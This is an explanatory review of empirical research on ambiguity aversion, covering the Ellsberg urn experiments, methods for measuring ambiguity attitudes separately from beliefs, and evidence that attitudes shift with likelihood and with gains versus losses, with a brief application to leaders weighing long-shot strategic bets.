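# Attitudes to ambiguity among experts, officials and strategic decision makers: the empirical evidence

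## Risk, ambiguity and the Ellsberg experiment

Decision theorists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, a person knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. Under ambiguity, the person knows the possible outcomes but knows their probabilities only partly or not at all. An insurer that covers ordinary car accidents faces something close to pure risk, because it can estimate the probabilities from decades of claims. It faces ambiguity when it prices cover for a kind of accident that has never happened. The economist Frank Knight made this distinction in 1921, using the word "uncertainty" only for the second kind.

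Since the 1960s psychologists and economists have asked whether people treat risk and ambiguity differently, and much of their evidence comes from a simple bet on coloured balls that the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The bet in its usual form cannot settle whether that evidence holds for people who make decisions for a living, such as executives, doctors, ministers and founders.

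### The theory that Ellsberg attacked

When Ellsberg wrote, many economists thought that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty made no practical difference, because they accepted subjective expected utility. This theory holds that a rational person gives every event one probability and acts on it as if it were known. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954. An observer can infer the probabilities from a person's choices. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry must think rain more likely. Savage proved that if someone's preferences obey seven conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. He offered the conditions as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow after thinking them over, so showing that people sometimes break them by mistake would not refute him. A critic had to find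 people who understood the rules and still chose not to follow them.

*Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015) traces the urn problem to Ellsberg's time as an analyst at RAND, a think tank that grew out of the US Army Air Forces. He also advised the Defense Department on the control of nuclear weapons and on decisions in a crisis. Working with pen and paper, he was trying to find gambles in which people's choices would reflect Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He thought the distinction mattered in investment and war planning, and he used urns because they made it easiest to see.

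### The bet and the arithmetic

Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, but the player does not know the mix in the second. Drawing the winning colour pays $100. Ellsberg asked people which urn they would rather draw from if red won, and then if black won. Most picked the first urn both times.

Suppose that such a person gives red a probability p in the unknown urn. Then:

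- preferring the known urn when red pays means 0.5 > p;
- preferring the known urn when black pays means 0.5 > 1 − p, and so p > 0.5.

No number is both below and above one half, so no single probability fits the two choices, and subjective expected utility fails.

A dislike of risk does not explain the pattern. Either urn pays $100 or nothing, so under the theory a person should choose whichever urn they think gives the better chance, however much they value the money. The contradiction arises only if the preferences are strict. Someone who thinks the urns are equally good can hold p = 0.5 and take the known one without breaking any rule. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, ruled out this explanation by making the known urn slightly worse. Players could bet $10 on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or choose one colour, green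 or yellow, to bet on from an urn that held those two colours in unknown proportion. Anyone who picks white must think green and yellow each have a chance of at most 49%, although the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's second version, which most people mean by "the Ellsberg paradox", uses a single urn holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first pair, which should not change which one people prefer. Yet the first choice implies that the chance of black is below one third, and the second implies that it is above.

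People who judge a known and an unknown chance equally likely to pay are ambiguity averse if they prefer the known one, ambiguity neutral if they are indifferent, and ambiguity seeking if they prefer the unknown one. A player who refuses to bet on red from the unknown urn because they suspect it is mostly black is acting on a belief, not on ambiguity aversion, which is why Ellsberg asked about both colours. Ambiguity seekers break Savage's rules just as averse people do, with the inequalities reversed. Ellsberg met some of them and thought their choice no less reasonable than the majority's.

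Ellsberg also suggested how a sensible person might arrive at either choice. In his 1961 rule, the player gives their best guess at the chance of winning a weight ρ, which reflects how far they trust it, and gives the remaining weight to the worst chance they think possible. For the unknown urn the best guess is 0.5 and the worst case is 0, so the bet is worth 0.5ρ, which is less than the known urn's 0.5 unless the player fully trusts the guess. His 1962 doctoral thesis also counted the best case. A player who gives the best case a share α of the remaining weight values the unknown urn at 0.5ρ + (1 − ρ)α, which is less than 0.5 if α is under one half and more than 0.5 if α is over it. Two people who trust their guess equally little can therefore choose different urns if one is optimistic (α over one half) and the other is pessimistic (α under one half).

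### Whether the choice is a mistake

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, raised the best-known objection in a 1961 comment published alongside Ellsberg's article. A player who fears the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which colour to back. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of winning is then ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half whatever r is, so the player seems to have no reason left to fear the urn. Ellsberg replied that mixing the bets with a coin changes the problem he had posed.

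Kuzmics and colleagues tested the objection more severely by using draws from the unknown urn in place of the coin. Before betting, subjects were to see two balls drawn from that urn, with replacement, and they had to write down in advance what they would bet after each possible pair. Green-then-yellow is exactly as likely as yellow-then-green, whatever the urn contains. A plan that bets on green after one of these pairs and yellow after the other therefore wins half the time when a mixed pair comes up, while a bet on white wins 49% of the time. White is the worse plan however pessimistic a subject is about the urn, so both subjective expected utility and the standard models of ambiguity aversion rule it out.

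Even so, 17 of the 27 subjects planned to bet on white after both mixed pairs, and one more chose a different plan that these models also rule out. When the experimenters asked the 17 what they would have done without the two draws, 15 said they would have bet on white. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the usual models may not be the right explanation even of the original Ellsberg choice. With 27 subjects the evidence is weak (the 95% interval for the share choosing ruled-out plans runs from 46% to 83%), and subjects could easily have overlooked a penalty of one percentage point. But the result makes it plausible that the bet partly measures a rule of thumb, "take the number you know", rather than a considered worry about bad odds. Training might be expected to weaken a rule of thumb but not a preference that someone has thought through.

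### How common aversion is

Ellsberg put his questions to people who came to his seminars and ran no experimental sessions. Most were faculty at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern and Yale or researchers at RAND, so the first people known to have faced the bet were highly expert. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, two of the leading economic theorists of the time, kept to Savage's rules. Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Jacob Marschak, an economist, and Norman Dalkey of RAND broke them cheerfully. Savage also broke them, and stood by his choice, the last time Ellsberg asked him. Ellsberg published no count, so these seminars show only that expertise does not guarantee neutrality to ambiguity.

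Laboratory experiments later measured how common ambiguity aversion is. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 experiments that used one of Ellsberg's urns and from which they could calculate the share of ambiguity-averse subjects. The mean share was 56.6% and the median 58.5%. Excluding the five highest and five lowest results raised the mean only slightly, to 57.1%. The means are not weighted by sample size, and the shares ranged from 8% to 93%.

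Much of the spread has to do with how studies treat subjects who are indifferent between the two urns. The study with 93% did not check for strict preference, so an indifferent subject who took the known urn could count as averse. Among the experiments that did check, for example by offering a bigger prize on the ambiguous bet, the average falls to 51.2%. The lowest result in the collection, 8% to 24% across two versions of the task, comes from *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013), in which subjects chose the events they bet on. A large majority of them were neutral, many others made choices that fitted no consistent attitude, and few were averse or seeking.

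Suspicion could also push the figures up, because subjects may fear that whoever filled the urn wants to save the research budget. Oechssler and Roomets dealt with this by using a machine whose results nobody, including themselves, could predict. Economics undergraduates at Heidelberg and Mannheim hammered nails into a board before they knew what it was for. The board became the back of a box, and rubber balls dropped in at the top bounced off the nails into white and black bags. The number of balls in each colour of bag determined how many yellow and blue marbles went into an urn of 30. The remaining marbles were green, and the subjects knew how many there were, which was nine in some groups and eleven in others.

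Each student made a single choice, between green and one of the other two colours, for a prize of €6. With nine green marbles, the other colours averaged 10.5 each, so a student who chose green gave up about five percentage points of expected chance to know the odds. With eleven green marbles, students who avoided green gave up expected chance instead. About 40% of subjects were ambiguity-averse and about 25% made ambiguity-seeking choices, although the students' written reasons allowed another interpretation of the second figure. The share of averse subjects was roughly the same in a control group that faced ordinary human-made ambiguity, so distrust of the experimenter does not seem to drive aversion, at least among these students. The 40% figure is well below the average of the earlier studies, which fits the suspicion that looser designs overstate ambiguity aversion.

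### What the standard bet leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a small gain at roughly even odds, or at one in three. *Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) reports that Ellsberg, in a commentary for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, argued that aversion may predominate in experiments because experimenters stayed so close to his own examples, which were all gains of moderate likelihood. When the chance is even, it is natural to fear that the true odds are worse, but when it is one in ten, the odds have little room to be worse and much more to be better, so people may start to hope. In experiments with more than 500 participants, Kocher and colleagues found that aversion gave way to neutrality or even ambiguity seeking once they moved to small chances or to losses.

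The standard subject is a student, who has usually made few decisions for other people and is betting a sum too small to matter. Senior decision makers may be more or less averse to ambiguity than students. Many have statistical training or long practice at acting on poor information, and either could make them more neutral. Some got their position by taking chances that others declined, so a group of founders may contain more ambiguity seekers than a lecture hall does. Others answer to boards or voters, who will ask afterwards why they did not take the option with the known odds, and this could make them more averse. Student averages therefore cannot substitute for tests of these groups. Researchers have offered versions of the bet to a few of them, including negotiators at the 2015 climate conference in Paris.

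Governments and economists already rely on assumptions about people's attitudes to ambiguity. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* (2024) describes how ambiguity aversion is used to explain puzzles, such as why shares have to pay so much more than safe bonds, and to promote policies. Theorists have used it to argue for rapid cuts in emissions and to explain why few people take up free genetic tests. If it does explain the low uptake of tests, a health service should give patients more precise odds, though that effort would be wasted if the explanation is wrong. Kocher and colleagues warn that a policy can do harm when it assumes the wrong attitude in the people it is aimed at. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review of the experimental work, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), found mixed results on whether attitudes measured in the laboratory correlate with behaviour elsewhere.

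The attitudes of a few individuals matter most when they decide for everyone else. The head of an AI company or a government may see a small chance of gaining lasting strategic or economic control by being first to develop very advanced AI, and nobody knows the odds. In experiments with bets on coloured balls, an average of 57% of subjects were averse to ambiguity. That gives little reason to expect caution from these leaders, because the possible gain is very large and unlikely, and they are not randomly chosen students.

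## How attitudes to ambiguity are measured

A choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds shows which a person prefers, but not how strongly. Someone who would give up one percentage point of their chance of winning to know the odds makes the same choice as someone who would give up twenty. Executives and ministers make decisions that depend on share prices, harvests and elections. People hold different beliefs about these, so their choices reflect both their beliefs and their attitude to not knowing the odds. Economists can now measure the strength of this attitude and separate it from beliefs, but their methods work less well on busy people than on students.

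### From a single choice to a matching probability

The simplest test offers one choice between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous bet. The ambiguous bet has a slightly bigger prize, so indifference can't explain a choice of the known odds. The test takes a minute or two and shows whether someone is averse to ambiguity, but not how strongly.

Researchers measure the strength of ambiguity attitudes with a choice list. Every row offers a choice between the same ambiguous bet, for example €20 if a share index rises during the next half hour, and a known chance of winning €20. The known chance grows from 0% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row, so people take the ambiguous bet in the upper rows and switch to the known chance further down. The known chance at which they switch is their matching probability, the chance they find exactly as good as the ambiguous bet. Someone who prefers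 the ambiguous bet to a 40% chance but not to a 45% chance has a matching probability of about 42%.

As with Ellsberg's urns, both bets pay the same prize, so a dislike of risk does not change the row at which people switch. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, proved that matching probabilities capture a person's attitude to ambiguity without a separate measure of their attitude to risk.

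With Ellsberg's two-colour urn, one matching probability is enough to identify a person's attitude. Nobody has a reason to think red more likely than black, so a neutral person's matching probability is 50%, and a person who answers 42% is averse to ambiguity. Natural events lack this symmetry, so someone who would rather bet on a rise in the price of copper than on a coin toss may like ambiguity or may expect copper to rise.

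### Measuring the attitude without knowing the beliefs

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, solved this problem without asking people what they believe. The researcher splits the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen. For a share index these could be that it falls by more than 0.2%, moves by less than that, or rises by more than 0.2%. The researcher then finds six matching probabilities, one for each single event and one for each pair, such as "falls or rises". Call the average for the single events m_s and the average for the pairs m_c. Two indices follow:

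- aversion: b = 1 − m_s − m_c
- insensitivity: a = 3 × (1/3 − (m_c − m_s))

Likelihood insensitivity means treating uncertain chances as closer to the middle than one judges them to be, so that small chances get too much weight and large ones too little.

Beliefs cancel out, as the case of an ambiguity-neutral person shows. This person's matching probability for every event equals their belief. Their beliefs about the three events add up to 1, so m_s is 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so their beliefs about the pairs add up to 2 and m_c is 2/3. Both ambiguity indices are then zero, whether the person expects the index to rise or fall sharply.

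Beliefs also cancel for people who are not ambiguity-neutral if their matching probability m is a linear function of their belief P, so that m = τ + σP for constants τ and σ. Averaging gives m_s = τ + σ/3 and m_c = τ + 2σ/3. Substituting these into the formulas gives b = 1 − 2τ − σ and a = 1 − σ, neither of which depends on P.

Suppose Anna and Tom both follow the line m = 0.16 + 0.6P, but Anna expects a quiet day on the stock market and Tom expects a rise.

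| Event | Anna's belief | Anna's matching probability | Tom's belief | Tom's matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 25% | 31% | 10% | 22% |
| Barely moves | 45% | 43% | 20% | 28% |
| Rises | 30% | 34% | 70% | 58% |
| **Average, single events (m_s)** | | **36%** | | **36%** |
| Barely moves or rises | 75% | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| Falls or rises | 55% | 49% | 80% | 64% |
| Falls or barely moves | 70% | 58% | 30% | 34% |
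| **Average, pairs (m_c)** | | **56%** | | **56%** |

Their answers differ on every line, but the averages are the same, so both have b = 1 − 0.36 − 0.56 = 0.08 and a = 3 × (1/3 − 0.20) = 0.4.

A b of 0.08 means mild aversion. The six matching probabilities average 46%, while a neutral person's would average 50%, so Anna gives up about four percentage points of her chance of winning per bet to avoid ambiguity. The index is twice that gap, so its maximum is 1. An a of 0.4 means that Anna's matching probabilities change by only 60% as much as her beliefs. If news raises her belief in an event from 30% to 50%, her matching probability rises by 12 points instead of 20.

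Ellsberg's 1962 rule leads to the same numbers, with a = 1 − ρ and b = (1 − ρ)(1 − 2α). Anna gives her best guess a weight ρ of 0.6. She divides the remaining weight between the best case, which gets a share α of 0.4, and the worst case, which gets 0.6, so she is slightly pessimistic.

We need both indices to describe Anna's attitude. Her line crosses the neutral one at a belief of 40%, so she avoids ambiguity when she thinks an event is more likely than that and seeks it when she thinks the event is less likely. An experimenter would call her ambiguity averse after asking only about likely gains, but ambiguity seeking after asking only about unlikely ones. Many people show this reversal, so b alone can be a misleading measure of their attitude when the chances are small.

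Even when people answer without error, the method is less reliable for very likely or very unlikely events. In *Belief hedges*, which sets out the theory behind the method, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) recommend using events that people judge to be between 5% and 95% likely, because choices about more extreme events are irregular. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) measured attitudes to very unlikely events directly. Subjects gave such an event more weight when it stood alone than when it was part of a larger event, and Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu warn against extrapolating from ordinary events to rare ones. If a leader sees a 2% chance of dominance, that event is therefore outside the range in which a and b are reliable.

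The result can also depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person may look averse to ambiguity when the three events are "red", "black" and "yellow". If the balls are numbered from 1 to 90, with the red ones first, the researcher can instead use "red", "not red and odd" and "not red and even". Each of these has a known chance of one in three, so the same person looks neutral.

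### Careless answers and time pressure

The formulas are valid only if people's answers reflect their preferences. Someone who always switches at 50% gets b = 0 and a = 1, the same as a person who truly can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, so careless answers can be mistaken for insensitivity.

Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, give an idea of how common mistakes are. They tested 2,177 adults from a representative Dutch panel in six waves between November 2018 and May 2021. The bets concerned what €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam share index would be worth six months later, and winners received €20. To keep the task easy, they replaced choice lists with three or four separate choices per event, adjusting the known chance after each answer.

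Even so, 14% of the comparisons that could reveal a contradiction did. For example, someone might value a bet on the investment ending above €1,100 more highly than a bet on it ending above €1,000, although the second bet wins whenever the first does. In each wave, 55% of people made at least one such mistake. Putting the panel's average matching probabilities into the formulas gives an aversion (b) of about 0.07 and an insensitivity (a) of nearly 0.8. The researchers' own estimates, which allow for random error, give the same aversion but a lower average insensitivity of 0.58. The unadjusted formula therefore seems to count a good deal of random error as insensitivity.

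Time pressure has a similar effect. In the 2016 draft of the paper by Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 104 students in Rotterdam bet on how the Amsterdam index would move during a session of about 25 minutes. Some had 25 seconds for each question. Average a was about 0.15 without time pressure and 0.34 with it, while b did not change. Without time pressure b was about −0.07, so these students were, if anything, slightly ambiguity seeking. The difference in a matters when comparing elites with students, because a minister who answers between two meetings may look more insensitive than a student who has half an hour.

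### Payment by random selection

A choice list produces many answers, and experimenters usually pay for only one, drawn at random. Several theorists, including Bade and Kuzmics, have argued since about 2011 that this draw can remove the ambiguity the experimenter wants to study. The argument is the same as Raiffa's, with the experimenter's random draw taking the place of his coin toss.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested how much paying subjects for one randomly drawn answer affects measured attitudes to ambiguity. Subjects saw two bags, each with two poker chips. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and the colours in the other were unknown. A win paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown bag. In the control group, 84 subjects picked a colour and then made a single choice of bag, which counted for certain. The other groups chose a bag for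 red and a bag for blue, and some also answered four further questions. Each person in these groups was paid for one randomly drawn answer.

Someone who considers the questions together can remove the ambiguity by choosing the unknown bag both times. Whichever colour is drawn, there is an even chance that the question about that colour is the one that counts. This gives an even chance of €10.20, which is better than the even chance of €10 from the known bag.

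In the control group 50% chose the known bag, and under random payment only 25% to 29% chose it for both colours. Baillon, Halevy and Li conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered their choices jointly. The results fit poorly with random answering, which would also have produced rates of 50% and 25% but would have led about a quarter of subjects in the two-question groups to choose the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue. Only 15 of the 174 subjects in those groups did so.

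In a 2020 follow-up with 215 subjects, the effect was smaller. Random payment lowered the rate of aversion by 11 percentage points, with weak evidence for any difference (p = 0.09). The researchers stopped early because of the pandemic, and they had also changed the design, filling the unknown bag only after drawing the question that would count. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but random payment probably hides some aversion, and most studies use it. Paying for a single choice gives a reliable but crude answer, while finding a matching probability risks making averse people look neutral.

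Drawing the question in advance does not clearly solve the problem. In one version of the main experiment, each subject began by picking a sealed envelope containing the question that would be paid, and ambiguity aversion was no more common than when the question was drawn at the end. Von Gaudecker and colleagues also fixed the paid question beforehand, though they report no sign of much hedging in their data.

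### Choices that the standard models cannot explain

Even a person who answers carefully, for a single certain payment, may avoid the unknown urn for reasons that the standard models leave out, as most of the subjects of Kuzmics and colleagues did. Thirteen of the 27 planned to bet on the unknown urn if the two preliminary draws gave them a reason to favour one colour, choosing green after two green draws and yellow after two yellow ones, but to go back to the known urn after a mixed pair.

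The same paper describes a 2017 experiment by Yang and Yao that supports the same conclusion. Subjects choose an urn, and two balls are drawn from it. They win a prize if the first ball is white, and another prize of the same value if the second is red. A higher share of white balls makes the first prize more likely and the second less likely by the same amount, so the expected winnings are the same for every mix. But the winnings vary less with an uneven mix than with an even one, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the unknown urn, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. Between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the version, made choices that the standard models rule out.

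Some people who appear ambiguity-averse may have trouble combining probabilities. Kuzmics and colleagues note that in a 2007 experiment by Halevy, ambiguity-averse people were largely the same people who miscalculated lotteries whose prizes were tickets for other lotteries, even though all the odds were known. Later work by Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker link. If the link is real, a low b among, say, fund managers could reflect better arithmetic rather than more comfort with unknown odds.

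### How averse people are on average

Given these problems, evidence from a different kind of task is useful. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 subjects made many investment decisions. In each decision, the subject divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in only one of three possible states. Subjects knew that one particular state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two. Asset prices changed between decisions. A subject who bought equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets would earn the same in both ambiguous states and so avoid the ambiguity. Doing this even when one of the two assets was cheaper would reveal a willingness to pay for certainty about the odds.

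For each subject and each model, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much of the budget the subject must have wasted through inconsistent choices if the model were true. They compared a model of ambiguity attitudes, in which people give extra weight to the worst or the best case, with a model in which people treat all three states as equally likely but may otherwise violate expected utility. In the second model, people do not distinguish between known and unknown chances.

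The ambiguity model fitted better for 42.9% of subjects, and the model without ambiguity attitudes fitted better for 44.8%. In the ambiguity model, the best-fitting weight on the worst case was slightly above one half, which means mild ambiguity aversion on average.

Neither model fully explains the subjects' choices. Only 20 of the 154 subjects chose in a way that was perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function. Subjective expected utility fitted 28.6% of subjects well, meaning that they wasted less than a tenth of their budget by its standard. Using whichever of the two models fitted each person better raised this to 50%. Some of the gain is automatic, because both models include expected utility as a special case and so can never fit worse. But the results agree with the Dutch panel's b of about 0.07, and both suggest that the average person pays only a little to avoid ambiguity.

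### How stable the measures are

Averages this close to zero could mean that most people are nearly neutral or that averse and seeking people cancel out, and the Dutch panel suggests the second. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted its members into four groups. The table gives each group's average b, converted from the paper's scale, which has half the range.

| Group | Share of people | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
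| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 |
| Very noisy | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 |

Members of the noisy group contradicted themselves about twice as often as the others, so their scores reveal little about their attitudes.

The groups would mean little if people moved between them at random, but people's attitudes appear stable once measurement noise is removed. The uncorrected correlation between a person's score in one of the first three waves and in one of the last three was only 0.25 for aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity, but a noisy measure would produce low correlations even if the trait were fixed. Von Gaudecker and colleagues corrected for this by using a person's score in one early wave to remove the noise from their score in another, and then predicting the later waves. The corrected figures were 0.95 for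 aversion and 0.97 for insensitivity, which are statistically indistinguishable from perfect stability.

The correction assumes that a person's errors in different waves are unrelated, so someone who misunderstands the task in the same way every six months will appear to have a stable attitude. Still, when the same people bet on winter temperatures in the Netherlands, their aversion matched their aversion on the stock market almost exactly after correction. Insensitivity carried over less well, with a coefficient of 0.6. This fits the view that aversion is a lasting taste and that insensitivity depends partly on how well someone understands the subject.

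The scores also predict behaviour outside the survey. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that people in the ambiguity-averse group were about eight percentage points less likely than near-neutral people to own risky assets, after controlling for wealth, education, numeracy and risk aversion. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker found that insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business, while ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to owning shares.

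### What changes with busy elites

Researchers who test executives, negotiators or politicians have to give up some of these safeguards. The full method needs six matching probabilities. At the Dutch panel's rate of three or four choices per event, that means 18 to 24 choices, plus time to explain the task. A researcher with five minutes of a delegate's time may have to settle for one event and its opposite, which gives a less reliable estimate of b and no estimate of a. With even less time, the researcher can use only Ellsberg's original choice.

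Another difficulty is that a €20 prize may motivate a student but hardly a chief executive, and large prizes for everyone would cost too much. One solution is to offer a large prize and pay only a few participants, drawn at random. Drawing which participants to pay does not create the hedging problem, which arises when one of a person's answers is drawn for payment, so that a bet on red balances a bet on black. A small chance of being paid may still be a weak reason to think hard about the questions.

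The samples are also small, because there are few ministers and only some agree to take part. If 50% of 80 respondents choose the known urn, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 61%. With 30 respondents it runs from about 32% to 68%, which is too wide to show whether the group differs from students. Baillon, Halevy and Li wanted 80 people in each group of their planned follow-up to detect even a difference as large as that between 50% and 27%.

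Low correlations between waves also make it hard to study individual leaders. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found stable attitudes only after combining several sessions with each of nearly 2,000 people. A single session with a chief executive would reveal little about that person, even if they answered every question carefully.

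## How the size of the chance and the sign of the outcome change the attitude

Whether the same person avoids or seeks ambiguity often depends on how likely the outcome is and on whether it is a gain or a loss. Likelihood insensitivity can explain both effects.

### From insensitivity to the fourfold pattern

The indices for aversion (b) and insensitivity (a) together determine the straight line that describes a person's choices. Solving their definitions for that line gives the matching probability of a gain that the person judges to have chance p:

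m(p) = (a − b)/2 + (1 − a)p

Anna, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.08, follows the line 0.16 + 0.6p. A gain that she judges 10% likely is worth as much to her as a known 22% chance, so she prefers the ambiguous bet to a known 10%. A gain that she judges 90% likely is worth only a known 70%, so there she prefers the known odds. Setting m(p) equal to p gives the chance at which her preference reverses:

p* = ½ − b/(2a)

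For Anna this is the 40% at which her line crosses the neutral one.

If b is zero, the reversal comes at 50%, however insensitive the person is. Aversion lowers that point, and if b is at least as large as a, the reversal disappears and the person avoids ambiguity for every gain. So a person can be averse on average and still like ambiguous long shots, as long as their insensitivity is larger than their aversion. The Dutch panel seems to contain many such people. Von Gaudecker and colleagues classed 27% of its members as ambiguity averse, and in that group b averaged 0.30 and a averaged 0.71, which puts the reversal at 29%. If the line holds for them, even these people typically prefer unknown odds when they judge a gain to be less than 29% likely.

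For a loss, the matching probability is the known chance of losing that a person finds as bad as the ambiguous one, so a high number now means dislike. An insensitive person still gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little. As a result, an unlikely loss seems worse when its odds are unknown and a likely loss seems less bad, which is the reverse of the effect on gains. The worst case is now a certain loss, so if Anna is as pessimistic about losses as about gains, her line becomes 0.24 + 0.6p.

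| Chance as Anna judges it | Known chance of winning that she finds as good | Attitude for a gain | Known chance of losing that she finds as bad | Attitude for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | Seeking | 30% | Averse |
| 50% | 46% | Averse | 54% | Averse |
| 90% | 70% | Averse | 78% | Seeking |

The rows for 10% and 90% form what researchers call the fourfold pattern, in which people are averse to ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses and seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

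### Testing all the combinations with one method

Before 2015, eight studies had measured attitudes for gains and losses at both low and moderate likelihoods, but differences in their methods could have produced the pattern. Kocher and colleagues therefore used a single procedure. They gave each of 501 participants in Germany €20 and one of seven bets. Two bets offered a 50% or 10% chance of winning €20, and two carried a 50% or 10% chance of losing €20, with no change otherwise. The other three mixed a gain of €10 with a loss of €10.

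The ambiguous bet was a draw from a bag of 100 coloured chips in unknown proportions. The bag held up to two colours for the 50% bets and up to ten for the 10% bets. Participants picked a personal colour before they knew what it was for, and they could inspect the bag afterwards, so they had little reason to suspect a trick. They first made a single choice between this bag and one holding exactly 50 or 10 chips that counted, then filled in a choice list that gave their matching probability. Kocher and colleagues classed people as near neutral if they switched at the row where the known chance equalled 50% or 10%, or at the next row.

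| Bet | Attitude that Kocher and colleagues expected | Share choosing ambiguity, everyone | Share near neutral | Share choosing ambiguity, without the near neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance to win €20 | Averse | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% of 26 |
| 50% chance to lose €20 | Seeking | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% of 17 |
| 10% chance to win €20 | Seeking | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% of 21 |
| 10% chance to lose €20 | Averse | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% of 25 |
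| 50% to win €10, 50% to lose €10 | Averse | 34.2% | 82.4% | 37.5% of 16 |
| 90% to win €10, 10% to lose €10 | Averse | 58.0% | 67.2% | 56.5% of 23 |
| 10% to win €10, 90% to lose €10 | Averse | 67.1% | 81.2% | 84.6% of 13 |

Across the whole sample the pattern is weak. Participants showed the usual ambiguity aversion for even chances of a gain, although in the single choice 38.9% took the ambiguous bag, a result that was only marginally significant (p = 0.076). For a 10% chance of a gain, 57.7% took the ambiguous bag, which could easily be random variation. The choice list, however, showed significant ambiguity seeking, with a median matching probability of about 12%, two percentage points above neutral.

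For unlikely losses, the results went against the prediction, since 46 of the 73 participants with this bet (63%) chose the ambiguous bag. Most of them were nearly neutral towards ambiguity. Of the 48 near-neutral participants, 39 chose the ambiguous bag, compared with 7 of the other 25. The reason is unclear, but the near-neutral participants' choice lists show that they would have paid very little for the unknown odds.

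The fourfold pattern was clear among the participants who were not near neutral, in both the choice lists and the single choices. Its appearance in the single choices counts against the objection that the layout of the lists produces it. But each of the four groups had only 17 to 26 of these participants, and the result for likely losses was not significant in the single choice. The experiment shows that groups of different people lean in the predicted directions, but it can't show that any individual has all four attitudes, since every participant faced just one bet.

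The neutral category is also broad, especially for small chances. In the 10% bets, the rows of the choice list were three percentage points apart, so someone who valued the ambiguous bet as highly as a known 12.9% chance would count as near neutral, despite overvaluing it by almost a third. For the 50% bets, the valuation could differ by at most a tenth under the same rule. The finding that most people are near neutral is therefore more reliable for moderate chances than for small ones.

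Kocher and colleagues also measured the participants' attitudes to bets with known odds. Here too, participants took risks for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses, and avoided risk for unlikely losses and moderately likely gains. People therefore tend to overvalue a small chance of a gain even when they know the odds, and some value it still more when they do not. However, the study found no significant correlation between individual participants' attitudes to risk and to ambiguity.

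### Bets that can be won or lost

Most decisions outside the laboratory can end in either a gain or a loss, but nobody seems to have measured attitudes to ambiguity for such bets before this experiment. The only consistent result was a preference for ambiguity in the bet with a 10% chance to win €10 and a 90% chance to lose €10. In that bet, 67.1% of participants chose the ambiguous bag, as did 11 of the 13 who were not near neutral, and the choice lists showed the same preference.

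Insensitivity predicts this, because an unlikely gain and a likely loss both favour ambiguity. By the same reasoning, people should avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely and a loss unlikely. The choice lists showed significant aversion for that bet, but in the single choice 58% took the ambiguous bag. For the even bet, participants clearly avoided ambiguity in the single choice but not in the list. Kocher and colleagues concluded that mixed bets give less robust results than pure gains or losses.

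The experiment offers some evidence that people with a small chance of success and a large chance of failure prefer not to know the odds. But the amounts were small and equal, and a venture that could return a hundred times its cost might produce a different attitude.

### Share indices and the theories that fit

Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, ran two experiments in which the outcomes depended on how share indices moved, and they found the fourfold pattern there too. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of the artificial way experimenters conceal the contents of an urn.

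Baillon and Bleichrodt used the results to compare theories. Models that assume a uniform attitude to ambiguity can't produce aversion in some cases and seeking in others, and they were inconsistent with most of the behaviour observed. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory fitted best. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a starting point and can weight uncertain events differently in each case. Ellsberg's 1962 rule, which economists now call alpha-maxmin expected utility when they apply it to a range of possible probabilities, fitted less well than prospect theory but better than the uniform models.

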